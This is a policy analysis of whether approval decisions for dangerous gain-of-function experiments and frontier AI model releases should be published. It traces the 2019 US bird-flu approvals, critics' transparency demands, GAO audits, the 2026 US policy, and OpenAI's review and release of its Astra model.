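# Should approval decisions for dangerous research and frontier AI models be made public?

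## What is an approval decision, and what could be published about it?

Prospective review is the examination of a planned experiment, AI training run or AI release before it happens. It ends in an approval decision, which can be yes, yes with conditions, delay or no. Governments that fund biology use it for a small class of experiments on pathogens that could start a pandemic if something went wrong. Companies that build AI use it for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because these might help someone break into computer networks or make a weapon. Reviewers in both fields produce documents, and whether outsiders should see them depends a good deal on the type of document.

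### How a bird-flu experiment gets approved

The biology at issue is called gain-of-function research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) broadly defines a gain of function as any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. The dispute concerns a small part of the field, in which scientists make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. The standard example is a pair of studies published in 2012 on H5N1 bird flu, which sometimes infects people but spreads poorly between them. The researchers altered the virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble human ones.

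For *High Risk Research* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed eight experts about this kind of work. Seven agreed that it can pose safety and security risks, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. A reviewer therefore has to weigh risks that most of these experts recognize against benefits they dispute.

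If a university laboratory wants federal money for such an experiment, the university's institutional biosafety committee first checks whether the containment, laboratory practices and staff training suit the organism. Officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), told GAO that they would not fund a proposal the committee had not approved. After the committee's review, outside scientists judge the proposal's merit.

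HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) added a further stage of review for the most dangerous work. It applied to proposals involving any "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning a pathogen that could cause a pandemic and that someone has made more transmissible or more virulent. The funding agency had to refer such a proposal to a department-level group with members from fields such as biosafety, law, ethics and public health. The group applied eight criteria, including that the benefits to society justified the risks, that no safer method was both feasible and equally effective, and that the institution had shown it could respond to an accident. The group then made a recommendation, and the funding agency made the decision.

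Four projects went through this stage, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a web page from ASPR, the HHS office that coordinated the reviews. Two were the bird-flu projects for which NIH released money in 2019. The third, referred that same year, came from a network of influenza research centres. The group found the project's enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed, and NIH funded only the rest. The fourth, referred in 2024, received no funding.

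The government has since replaced the guidance the framework was based on. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding any "dangerous gain-of-function research". If a proposal might meet that definition, a single independent body is to review it and advise the funding agency, which still makes the decision.

### How an AI model gets approved

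An AI developer mostly reviews its own models, using a safety framework, which is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one. Nine of the twelve policies included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development.

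OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. The company may not release a model at the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also needs such safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how an internal panel of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work. The panel then judges the remaining risk and advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership makes the decision, with oversight from a committee of the board.

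OpenAI's model Astra went through this process in 2026. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the protections, which it now judged sufficient. It released the model two days later. The same post disclosed that on 28 August OpenAI had restarted a large training run that it had kept on hold until new security requirements were in place. Approving training and approving release are separate decisions, and a company can announce either without the other.

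*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework it was using to judge Astra. Governments sometimes take part in such decisions, as in the voluntary federal AI review that the United States set up in June 2026, but the announced decision on Astra was the company's own. The main difference from laboratory research is that an AI developer rules on a product it hopes to sell, while a funding agency rules on somebody else's project.

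### What a decision record contains

A decision record is all the written material a review produces. A reviewer could publish some parts of it and withhold others. The table lists nine of these parts and shows what HHS made public about the influenza centres' proposal and what OpenAI did in its post on Astra.

| Part of the record | What it covers | Influenza centres' proposal, referred 2019 | Astra, released 2026 |
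|---|---|---|---|
| That a review took place | The bare fact, with a date | Public, with the year of referral | Public |
| Subject | The experiment, training run or model under review | Project named; award details in an NIH database | Model named, with the capability at issue |
| Reviewers | Names, or at least expertise and interests | Group named, members not | None named in the post |
| Criteria | The standard for a yes | Eight criteria, public since 2017 | The two tests for the Critical level, and the requirement that safeguards sufficiently minimise severe harm |
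| Evidence | Test results, risk analyses, safety plans | ASPR mentions a risk-benefit analysis and a safety plan and reproduces neither | Selected test results, with more promised for the system card |
| Outcome | Yes, yes with conditions, delay or no | No to the enhanced-pathogen work | Yes, after a delay |
| Conditions | What the applicant must change or keep to | NIH funded only the remaining work | Advanced cyber features for a small group of testers; added monitoring |
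| Rationale | Why the reviewers decided as they did | None given | Safeguards judged strong enough, with a description of each |
| Dissent | Votes against, minority opinions | None mentioned | None mentioned |

The system card in the evidence row is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The dissent row is empty for both cases, so an outsider cannot tell whether everyone agreed or dissent went unreported. The rationale row is also empty for the influenza proposal. Under the 2017 framework, research that failed any of the eight criteria had to receive a negative recommendation, so a reader can guess that the proposal failed at least one but cannot find out which.

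### Four different demands

People who want more openness about these decisions may want the rules, the outcome, the reasons or the deliberations made public. They often call all four "transparency".

Publishing the rules lets everyone know in advance what reviewers will look for. The 2017 framework did this, and so does a company's safety framework. Readers learn how proposals should be handled, but not what happened to any particular one.

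The outcomes of approval decisions can be published as totals. For select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the United States regulates most tightly, the government issues an annual report showing how many restricted experiments officials reviewed and how many they approved or denied. The Government Accountability Office lists this among the information that the Department of Health and Human Services already shares. A published outcome can also be specific, as when OpenAI announced that it would release a named model with one set of features restricted.

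Reasons explain how the evidence led to the outcome. For the two bird-flu projects it found acceptable, the HHS group concluded that no equally effective and less risky method could answer the same question. ASPR published that conclusion as a short reason, but the page does not include the analysis that would let a virologist check whether a safer method existed.

Deliberations are what the reviewers wrote and argued before reaching the decision, including drafts, minutes and votes. Local biosafety committees now have to make some of this public. Under NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), institutions must post the approved minutes of every meeting held since June 2025, with permitted redactions. The minutes need not contain reasons, though. When the committee of Nova Southeastern University (2025) renewed a project that month by five votes to none, with no abstentions, the entry under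 "Discussion" was just a note that one member had not yet arrived to vote. By contrast, OpenAI's post on Astra gives several pages of reasons but no record of a debate.

Confusing these demands has practical consequences. GAO found that HHS agencies had shared the outcomes of their risk reviews, and the steps taken to reduce risk, with other parts of the government but not with the public. When the auditors asked about this, officials from two of the agencies pointed out that their websites had information about review procedures, such as the criteria. That would satisfy someone who wanted to know the rules, but the auditors wanted outcomes.

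The law can also compel publication. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request the records of a US federal agency, subject to nine exemptions, and a request can cover any of the four. FOIA applies only to records that an agency holds, so it gives no access to minutes that never leave a company.

### The decision is not the research, and not the model

All four demands concern the review. None requires a laboratory to publish its findings or a company to let anyone use its model. Disclosing a review is easily confused with disclosing results because the most famous dispute in the field, over the H5N1 ferret studies in 2011 and 2012, was partly about results. The Congressional Research Service lists the security risk of publishing the findings among the original concerns, along with the risk that the virus might escape. By then NIH had already funded the work. A government could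 publish its reasons for funding an experiment and still ask the scientists to leave the method out of their paper, or it could choose not to disclose the funding decision and let a journal publish the full results.

The same combinations occur in AI. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported which danger level the model had reached and that only a small group of testers would get its strongest features. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) made public the company's decision to withhold a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, from public use until it could meet the company's own safety standards.

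The evidence behind an approval decision is the hardest part to separate from dangerous information. A risk analysis may have to describe an experiment in enough detail for someone to copy part of it, and a test report on a model may contain examples of the model's harmful outputs.

### Who would read it, and the case on each side

A decision record has at least four possible audiences, although "public" suggests only one. The general public includes the people who live near a laboratory and the people who use a model. A legislature decides on budgets and laws and has its own auditors. Regulators and other government offices may need the details in order to act. Independent experts can judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, which most members of the other groups cannot. A reviewer can inform one audience without informing the others. In December 2024, for example, HHS agencies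 sent the White House a report on the outcomes of certain risk reviews and the safety measures attached to them, but GAO could find no public equivalent. The U.S. government's 2026 policy makes a similar division. The new review body must report publicly each year on its recommendations, while the funding agencies send separate annual reports to three senior White House officials.

One argument for disclosure is that the public bears the risk. The Congressional Research Service notes that in the debate over pathogens, the public consists of everyone who could fall ill or die, and that some experts think these people should have a say in which risks are acceptable. They can hardly have a say in decisions they never hear about. GAO argues that when accidents are unlikely but could have very far-reaching effects, overseers should share key information with the people most affected. It says this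 would give the public, Congress and scientists some assurance that procedures for managing the risk exist. Disclosure would also let outsiders compare the decision with the published criteria. Supporters think this is most needed when the reviewer has a stake in the outcome, as a company does when it approves its own product.

But there are three reasons to withhold information about these decisions. The first is information hazard, the risk that true information will spread to people who can do harm with it. Some of the literature that GAO reviewed cites 2001 experiments that produced a mousepox strain able to defeat vaccines, which raised fears that terrorists might apply the same techniques to smallpox. A decision record for such an experiment might name the genetic change and explain why the reviewers expected it to work. With Astra, the hazardous information concerned software flaws.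 During testing, the model found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, and OpenAI disclosed that they existed while it was still reporting the details to the software's maintainers.

Commercial confidentiality protects information that competitors could use against a company or inventor, such as an unpatented method, a product's design or a launch date. Its defenders also argue that applicants will tell reviewers less if they expect the information to be published. Under the 2026 policy, institutions must report privately funded dangerous research to their main federal funder, and the U.S. government has agreed to treat those reports as proprietary business information where appropriate. Local committees also protect commercial secrets. For example, the biosafety committee at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga (2025) recorded that it may black out a project's title only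 where trade and patent secrets, or campus or national security, are involved.

Security is a separate ground for withholding information. It concerns the protection of places, people and defences, so it can cover facts that would be very useful to a thief but no help to someone trying to build a weapon. A file may show where a laboratory stores a virus, who has access to it or what the intelligence services think of a foreign collaborator. In AI, it may describe how a company's monitoring recognises an attack, which would be useful to an attacker. The U.S. government tells the new review body to omit from its public reports anything that might compromise national security or the safety and security of research activities, along with sensitive information about identifiable people.

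## What happened when the United States approved bird-flu experiments without announcing it?

In 2018 NIH referred two bird-flu projects to the HHS review group, which found both acceptable. Neither agency announced this, and the public learned of it in February 2019, when *Science* reported that the experiments could resume. In the debate that followed, officials had to explain why they kept such reviews closed and critics to specify what they wanted made public.

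The scientists, Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Ron Fouchier of Erasmus MC in the Netherlands, were already well known for leading the H5N1 ferret studies behind the dispute of 2011 and 2012. After the outcry, they and other flu scientists agreed to pause the work, according to The Intercept (2022). In October 2014 the U.S. government began a pause of about three years in funding for selected gain-of-function research on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS.

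### Openness in the 2017 rules

The government used the pause to consult people on the risks and benefits. According to NIH (2019), every step of that process was open to the public and included public comments. But the consultation was about general rules, and those rules would determine how much anyone heard about a particular experiment.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) described how departments should review work with enhanced pathogens. An agency that decided to fund such a project was to send the office its decision, risk-benefit analysis and risk management plan. The office would share these with other agencies, except where proprietary, privacy or classification rules prevented it. The guidance addressed public disclosure in one sentence, under which agencies' review mechanisms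 should, as far as possible, "provide transparency to the public regarding funded projects".

That wording covers only projects that receive money, so an agency could turn an experiment down and never mention it. It also doesn't define "transparency", which might mean a project title in a database or the whole risk analysis. The guidance was not binding, but an agency that adopted a review consistent with its provisions would meet the requirements for lifting its own funding moratorium. Within a year, White House staff were also supposed to coordinate an assessment that would cover how to provide transparency and public engagement.

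HHS did not carry the sentence over into the framework it adopted in December 2017. The funding agency has to report relevant information on its decisions to HHS and the White House, but nobody has to publish anything about them. The framework mentions transparency only in its last section, where HHS commits to asking the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of experts that advises the government, to review the process from time to time. The board can tell the public how well the system works in general, but that is little help to someone who wants to know whether a nearby laboratory is about to make a virus more transmissible.

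NIH lifted the funding pause on the day the framework came out. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported at the time that experts who had taken part in the discussions welcomed this. Some thought the framework left key questions unanswered, such as how scientists should responsibly report their findings in journals.

### Two approvals and a database entry

According to the HHS web page about the reviews, both bird-flu projects passed scientific peer review in 2013 and received funding. The 2014 pause applied to both, so the money went to other research within the same awards. In 2018 the funding agency sent both projects to the review group, with a risk-benefit analysis and a risk mitigation plan for each. The group recommended changes intended to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, and these changes became terms of the awards.

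Kawaoka's project again involved altering bird-flu viruses so they could spread among ferrets. Rebecca Moritz, who managed the university's work with select agents, said in a statement that the team wanted to identify changes that could let the viruses spread easily among people (University Research Park, *UW-Madison scientist allowed to resume controversial flu research*). The findings were meant to help health officials watch for those changes in nature and begin to stockpile vaccines and antivirals.

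NIH disclosed the new round of work in Wisconsin through an update to RePORTER, its online database of grants. PBS Wisconsin reports that critics were unhappy with this. Entries in the database are public, but it covers every project that NIH supports, so few people will come across a particular entry unless they are already looking for that grant.

On 1 March The New York Times reported that federal officials had confirmed the approvals, according to ASCP's news digest *Previously Banned Research Into Potentially Deadly Flu Virus Can Resume* (2019). HHS had approved both projects, but NIH had so far agreed to fund only the Wisconsin work, according to a Times report that also appears as Pulse Uganda's *Studies of deadly flu virus once banned are set to resume*. Fouchier expected a decision on his own project after an inspection of his laboratory that month. One of the two funding decisions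 was therefore still pending when the news broke, though the review behind it was closed to the public.

Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that funded the research, told the newspaper that Kawaoka's proposal had gone through "multiple layers of review and examination". That may be true, but outsiders had no document to check it against.

In the same report, Moritz explained that local fire departments had instructions never to enter the virus laboratory and to let it burn if there was a fire. If someone fell ill inside, trained staff had to decontaminate them before emergency crews could reach them. Firefighters and neighbours would want to know this, and the university evidently saw no danger in telling a national newspaper. So at least part of a safety plan can be public, even for one of the most contentious laboratories in the field.

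On 27 February, Thomas Inglesby, who directs the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins, and Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, published an article in The Washington Post headlined "The U.S. is funding dangerous experiments it doesn't want you to know about". According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's summary, *Transparency needed around potentially dangerous experiments on deadly viruses*, they objected that the government had confirmed the funding only after a reporter uncovered it. But they also wrote, "Ultimately, public awareness is not enough." They wanted people to debate the risks and benefits of such experiments, and because viruses cross borders, they wanted the debate to lead to international regulation.

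### What officials then disclosed

NIH's director, Francis Collins, responded on 5 March with a statement about the agency's "commitment to transparency". He confirmed that the HHS group had reviewed two proposals and found the research acceptable, and that the awards incorporated its suggestions, but he did not name either project. NIH said the review itself was closed to preserve confidentiality and let reviewers criticise proposals candidly. Collins added that anyone could look up a project in the database once NIH had funded it, and that HHS intended to link to the reviewed projects from its biosafety website.

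HHS did publish a page about the experiments. It includes the history above and the brief finding on safer methods, but does not specify the changes the group asked for. HHS says NIH's support for both projects has since ended, but gives no reason. The page also omits the risk-benefit analyses, although NIH had sent the group one for each project. Under the White House guidance, NIH should also have sent them to the president's science office when it funded the work.

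HHS handled the next case the same way. In January 2020, NPR asked for general details of a third proposal, which was then under review. The department replied that the pre-funding review was not public, but that people would be able to find the project in the database if it passed and NIH funded it, according to *How Much Should The Public Be Told About Research Into Risky Viruses?* (2020), an NPR story republished by the Texas station KETR.

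The third proposal came from the network of influenza centres, and HHS has since published two accounts of its outcome. In the earlier one, HHS wrote that the group had found a subset of the enhanced-pathogen work acceptable with additional safeguards, but that NIH's infectious-disease institute had decided to spend all the money on approaches that did not involve such pathogens. According to the later version of the page, from ASPR, the group found the enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed. Both can be true if the group rejected the original plan but would have accepted a smaller and safer one. Still, whether readers think the funder or the reviewers stopped the work will depend on which version they read. The group's written recommendation would probably clear this up.

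A list of reviewed projects also leaves out the proposals that were never referred for review. Under the framework, the funding agency itself decides which proposals meet the definition and need a referral. HHS listed three referrals on the earlier version of its page. Scientists may have rarely proposed such work, or NIH may have flagged too little of it. To tell which, an outsider would need to know something about the proposals that NIH considered but did not refer.

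### What the critics wanted published

In January 2020, Inglesby and Lipsitch followed their complaint with a list of proposals, *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020). They first asked for the reviewers' names to be made public, so that outsiders could check whether the group covered all the disciplines that the framework called for. NIH already publishes the names of committee members who review ordinary grants. They also wanted most of the reviewers to have no institutional conflicts of interest, which meant not working for the funding agency or its parent or sister agencies. They accepted that full independence might not be practical.

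Their most demanding proposal was that the government should publish its assessment of each experiment's risks and benefits, along with any dissenting views, before releasing any money. Inglesby's slides for the advisory board, *Perspectives on Transparency and Security Regarding Enhanced PPP Research* (2020), added that the public should have a chance to comment on the assessment. These changes would make a closed recommendation more like a planning application, with a file that people can read while the decision can still change.

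Inglesby and Lipsitch thought NIH was right not to publish its reviews of ordinary grants. Those reviews decide which scientific projects get limited funding, and if the reviewers choose badly, a better project goes unfunded. A bad choice about a potential pandemic pathogen could start an epidemic among people who had no part in the competition for funding. They concluded that the public's interest in safety should outweigh a scientist's interest in keeping a plan confidential. They were willing to leave out details that would help a rival laboratory, as long as the decision still made sense without them.

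Other proposals were about who answers for the decision. The two authors could not tell at what level of government the 2019 experiments had been approved. They noted that NIH's own rules require its director's signature before researchers give a microorganism drug resistance that could make a disease harder to control. An experiment that might start a pandemic, they argued, should need the signature of the director or the health secretary. They also wanted to require the agreement of state or local public health authorities, as had happened with a high-containment laboratory in Boston.

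They also proposed a plan for privately funded work, which the HHS framework did not cover. Private funders would set up similar reviews and disclose the deliberations and reasoning before approving anything. Journals would consider a paper on an enhanced pathogen only if it came with a report of the review, including the reviewers' identities and qualifications, the risk and benefit calculations, and any dissent. Privately funded scientists would then have a strong reason to submit to an open review, because their results might be hard to publish without one. But the plan depends on journals acting together, and journals see a paper only after the experiment has been done.

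The authors argued that HHS's secrecy was inconsistent with the White House guidance. That is a fair reading of the guidance's spirit, since a review that gives the public neither names nor reasons can hardly be as transparent as possible. The case that HHS broke a rule is weaker. The guidance was advisory and addressed transparency only for funded projects, and NIH could reply that every funded project was in its database.

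Lipsitch also thought the government should not fund certain gain-of-function studies at all, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Debating the transparency surrounding risky pathogen research*. A scientist in Kawaoka's position might suspect that a call for more openness was really a way to stop the work. But the argument from public risk does not depend on opposing the experiments. People who support them also have a reason to want the case for each one published, if the case is good.

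Inglesby also argued, in an NPR story that KETR carried, that an open process with outside voices would increase confidence among people who worry about this research. That prediction may well be right about specialists like himself, since scientists who follow the field had lost confidence and could explain why. But the objections in this episode came from experts and reporters, so they are a poor guide to how the people of Madison or Rotterdam would have reacted to a published risk analysis.

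### Why NIH and the scientists wanted limits

Carrie Wolinetz, NIH's associate director for science policy, presented the official case in the same story. She called the question "a little bit tricky" because the discussions happen before NIH decides on funding, and government rules protect conversations at that stage. Confidentiality stops one scientist from stealing another's idea for an experiment, and it lets reviewers say what they think of a proposal. If a study seemed too alarming to fund, publicising the idea might also be unwise.

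These are ordinary reasons for closed peer review, but they fit the 2019 approvals less well than they fit a new grant application. According to HHS's history, both projects had already passed peer review and received awards, and NIH had merely moved the money to other work when the pause began. The general idea was also already public, since the same two scientists had become famous for it in 2012. NIH could answer that releasing the money was a new funding decision and that the detailed plans were still worth protecting. But a rule about conversations before an award doesn't explain why the reasons stayed secret afterwards. To defend that, NIH needs the argument that reviewers would be less candid if they expected anyone to read their comments later.

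Both scientists were open to more disclosure than the government had volunteered in 2019. Kawaoka told NPR by email that he wanted NIH to be open about its funding decisions and how it reviews such work, as long as this did not compromise security or the safety of the staff. Fouchier said he would have no problem with the public knowing a "coarse outline" of his plans, though he left the matter to NIH and the government.

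Moritz raised a more serious difficulty, which is that some security requirements might have to stay secret to protect the public. She said the government review contained sensitive information because the university had to describe in detail how someone could misuse the research. A more thorough description makes the document more dangerous. In their commentary, Inglesby and Lipsitch would allow omissions that protect a scientist's competitive position, but they did not address passages that might help an attacker. Yet Inglesby warned in the NPR story that once scientists publish a way of making a pathogen more dangerous, nobody can take the information back. The same must be true of a risk assessment that explains the method.

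Moritz's point is a good reason to remove passages from a risk assessment before publishing it, but it does little to justify concealing that a review took place, what it concluded or what expertise the reviewers had. Nobody could learn how to misuse a virus from that information.

### The advisory board takes up the question

The board met in a hotel in Bethesda, Maryland, on 23 and 24 January 2020, as a new coronavirus was spreading in China. Its discussion of closed meetings was open to the public, and NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) Meeting* (2020) offers recordings of both days, the minutes and the speakers' slides. The programme listed Inglesby and Lipsitch on a panel with three other speakers, including the virologist Vincent Racaniello (NSABB, 2020). On the second day, officials explained how peer review works at NIH and the National Science Foundation,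 and people who run laboratories described how they talk to their neighbours. Members of the public had fifteen minutes at the end to comment.

David Resnik, a bioethicist at NIH who was not speaking for the agency, argued in *Balancing Transparency and Security* (2020) that because disclosure matters so much to science and society, those who want to restrict it should bear the burden of proof. He also acknowledged that reviewers need confidentiality to speak candidly and to be protected from retaliation, and that applicants need it to protect their research. However, he noted that disclosure may not threaten a scientist's priority once the research is complete, which suggests that records could be released later even if they have to stay confidential at first.

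Resnik also listed ways to disclose part of a record, such as giving information to selected audiences or sharing reviewers' comments without their names. Sharing comments without names would address much of NIH's concern about candour. HHS could publish a list of members, as NIH does for its ordinary committees, and release the comments separately without attribution. Readers might still guess who made a comment in a small group with only one virologist and one lawyer.

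In *Charge to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, NIH had made "Balancing Security and Public Transparency" the first phase of the board's work, with its own working group and report (Wolinetz, 2020). A broader evaluation of the policies on risky research was to follow. Three years passed, most of them during the Covid-19 pandemic, before the board endorsed a set of changes. Meanwhile, Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in The New York Times that critics continued to complain that the evaluations happened largely in secret.

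The board unanimously approved its draft recommendations in January 2023. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2023), they included proposals to extend oversight to less dangerous pathogens and to end the exemptions for vaccine development and virus surveillance. These changes would bring more experiments under review but would not let the public see the outcomes.

The government announced a new policy in May 2024. Lipsitch gave it an A minus and found it much clearer than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public would still get no detailed information about the research under evaluation. "The transparency is far from transparent," he told Zimmer and Mueller (2024). Government auditors at GAO later recommended that HHS share key information from its risk reviews with researchers, Congress and the public, as appropriate. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed.

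## What must be disclosed about approvals of dangerous pathogen research now?

The policy of 20 July 2026 requires a yearly public report on the U.S. government's reviews of potentially dangerous pathogen research. The new independent body that advises agencies on whether to fund such research must produce the report and cover the recommendations it has made. The 2017 HHS framework, under which officials approved the two bird-flu projects, did not require such a report. However, the new requirement's wording would let the body publish very little.

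### The review body's annual report

The body can leave something out on five grounds: national security, the safe and secure conduct of research, companies' confidential information, sensitive details about identifiable people, and legitimate intellectual property. The U.S. government tells the body not to release anything that "might" compromise one of these, so a possible risk is enough to withhold information. The policy doesn't assign anyone to check how the body applies the grounds.

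The policy doesn't specify what else the report should contain. The body could name each proposal and explain its advice, or it could apparently meet the requirement by just counting the proposals it supported and opposed. The report also covers the body's advice, not the final decision, which the funding agency makes and which can go against that advice. A reader could look up whether an agency had funded a project against the body's advice only if the report named the project.

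The public may also learn of a recommendation late. The body should normally finish a review within 90 days, or within 30 if an agency asks for a faster one because of an emergency or a critical national security need. The agency could then fund the experiment months before the next annual report, so the report would come too late for the public comments that Inglesby and Lipsitch had wanted.

The two critics also asked for the reviewers' names, and they may get them. The body must provide the names of its officials and experts and confirm that none of them has a conflict of interest. The policy doesn't specify who receives the names, but the U.S. government describes the body as "public-facing" on its web page about the policy, so the names seem meant to be published. The policy also lists the fields members should come from, including molecular biology, biosafety, ethics and law enforcement,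 so anyone who had the names could check whether a field was missing.

The public may not see the criteria. HHS published its eight criteria in 2017, before the group had reviewed anything. The new body will write its own criteria, charter and procedures, but the policy doesn't require it to publish them. The ban applies to research that could have "significant negative societal consequences", and two careful reviewers might disagree about whether a given experiment could. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper, recommends that agencies adopt an objective and transparent framework with defined criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research. Without a framework like that, outsiders would find it hard to judge whether the body had decided correctly.

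The body will review only proposals that a scientist, an institution or an agency has flagged as potentially dangerous. Before they apply for money, scientists must state in writing whether their project meets the definition. After the 2019 approvals, outsiders could not tell whether NIH was flagging too few projects. The new body will be able to check, because each year it may audit a random sample of up to a quarter of the statements that a project does not meet the definition. But the annual report has to cover only the body's recommendations to agencies, so the public may never learn what the audits find.

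### What the executive order promised

President Trump called for the new policy in May 2025, in Executive Order 14292, and described a more open system than the one that followed. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), directed the president's science office to include in the policy a reporting mechanism to inform the public about research programmes and awards. The table compares that instruction with the policy.

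| | Executive order, May 2025 | Policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the public receives | A source of information about research programmes and awards | An annual report on the review body's recommendations |
| Work that the government has stopped or suspended | Included where the law permits | No public listing required |
| Privately funded work at institutions with federal money | Included as far as the law permits | Reported to the institution's main federal funder |
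| Grounds for withholding | National security and legitimate intellectual property | The same two and three more |

Under the order's system, someone living near a laboratory could have looked up what it was doing. Under the policy, that person might see only a national total. The policy doesn't direct agencies to disclose more, but they still could, since the order's provisions stay in effect until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review. They could also include a public list of awards in that guidance.

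The order and the policy differ most on privately funded research. Under the policy, an institution reports each year on its privately funded work to its main federal funder, which passes the information on to the president's science office, national security adviser and budget director. The government promises to treat these reports as proprietary only "as appropriate". This leaves some room for disclosure, since the existence of an experiment is not always a trade secret, but no step in the process requires anyone to publish anything.

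A company that takes no federal money may not have to report at all. The government only encourages such companies to adopt equivalent procedures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), federal policy, apart from the rules on select agents, generally doesn't cover privately funded research. The government acknowledges in the policy that it would need new legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research by U.S. organisations.

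### Does the review body exist yet?

Agencies had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to establish the body. They do not appear to have publicly announced that they did so, and the body does not appear to have published anything. It may still exist, because agencies could have appointed members without publicity. The policy sets no date for the first annual report, and even a body that started on time might not produce one before late 2027.

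The end of the funding pause would be an indirect sign that the review body is in place. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH has identified as potentially dangerous gain-of-function research remain paused until it sets its own requirements. The government will lift the pause once agencies have published their guidance and the body has been set up.

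The government has already missed one deadline. The executive order gave the science office 120 days, until early September 2025, to replace the old policy, but the office took until July 2026. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2026) called the new policy a milestone in keeping his pledge of "strong and transparent oversight".

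The agencies that fund research will set up the body, even though the policy describes it as an independent third party. Reason (2025) reported that biosafety advocates ideally want independent, public oversight outside the department that funds the work, and that this would require Congress to act. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board for this purpose. GAO says the board would review and approve federal funding for high-risk life sciences research. That would give it more power than a purely advisory body.

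Senator Rand Paul reported the bill without amendment in September 2025. Under the House text from Rep. Morgan Griffith's office, the board could vote to bring more categories of research under review and would publish those categories in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. These notices would help scientists and the public follow changes in the rules, but they would not cover the board's decisions in individual reviews.

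### What HHS shares only inside the government

In a January 2026 report, GAO examined how much HHS agencies disclose about their reviews. Over two years, its auditors studied the four HHS agencies that fund or conduct pathogen research: NIH, ASPR, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They read policies, guidance and review forms, interviewed officials, and searched government websites between July 2024 and January 2025 to see what the public could find. They then compared the results with federal standards for internal control and GAO's own principle of transparency.

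GAO found the review procedures broadly consistent with federal biosafety guidance. But it did not examine whether the agencies followed those procedures, and it left out grant money that a recipient passes on to another institution. A department with a sound procedure can still approve the wrong experiment, and checking for that would require reading the decisions, which GAO's study was not designed to do.

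Two of the public sources that GAO found give outcomes. One is the annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program, which HHS and the Department of Agriculture run jointly. It gives counts of restricted experiments, which laboratories need permission to start. These include giving a select agent a drug-resistance trait that could make the disease harder to control, and combining parts of the original SARS virus with the virus that causes Covid-19. GAO used the report for 2023, which came out in October 2024. If the programme had approved an experiment in January 2023, the public would have waited 21 months to see it counted in a total that doesn't identify individual experiments.

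The other source is ASPR's web page on the four projects that NIH referred for department-level review. According to GAO's summary, three became acceptable only after changes or cuts, and the fourth received no money. This is some evidence that the reviewers didn't approve projects automatically, but it is hard to conclude much more from four cases without the full analyses.

Agencies gave the White House considerably more. A federal policy from 2012 covered "dual use research of concern", meaning life sciences research whose results someone could misapply to cause serious harm. It required agencies to send the president's homeland security adviser a regular inventory of such work. The inventory had to include:

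- the number of projects that used any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins
- the number that officials expected to produce any of seven listed effects, such as greater transmissibility
- the number that met the full definition of dual use research of concern
- a summary of the risks of those projects and of the measures to reduce them.

GAO read the December 2024 edition, which had no public equivalent. The agencies could probably have prepared one with little extra work, because they had already compiled the totals and summarised the risks. They would have had to check the summaries for sensitive passages, but they could probably have published the totals online unchanged.

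The auditors published some figures themselves. NIH told them that it supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed pathogens and toxins between December 2017 and June 2024. Many last several years, so adding the annual figures would count some projects more than once. FDA had never refused money or approval for pathogen research because of its risks. As of December 2024, neither ASPR nor FDA had funded any dual use research of concern or any work with enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. HHS commented on a draft of the report before GAO released it, so the department evidently had a chance to object to these figures.

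### Why officials had not published it

FDA officials told GAO that they did not share this information with the public because nobody required them to. Officials at ASPR and CDC said they would support publishing general information, including how many proposals their agencies had reviewed and how many they had turned down because of risk. CDC officials added that agencies should consider how complex the research is and whether a release would expose proprietary or private information.

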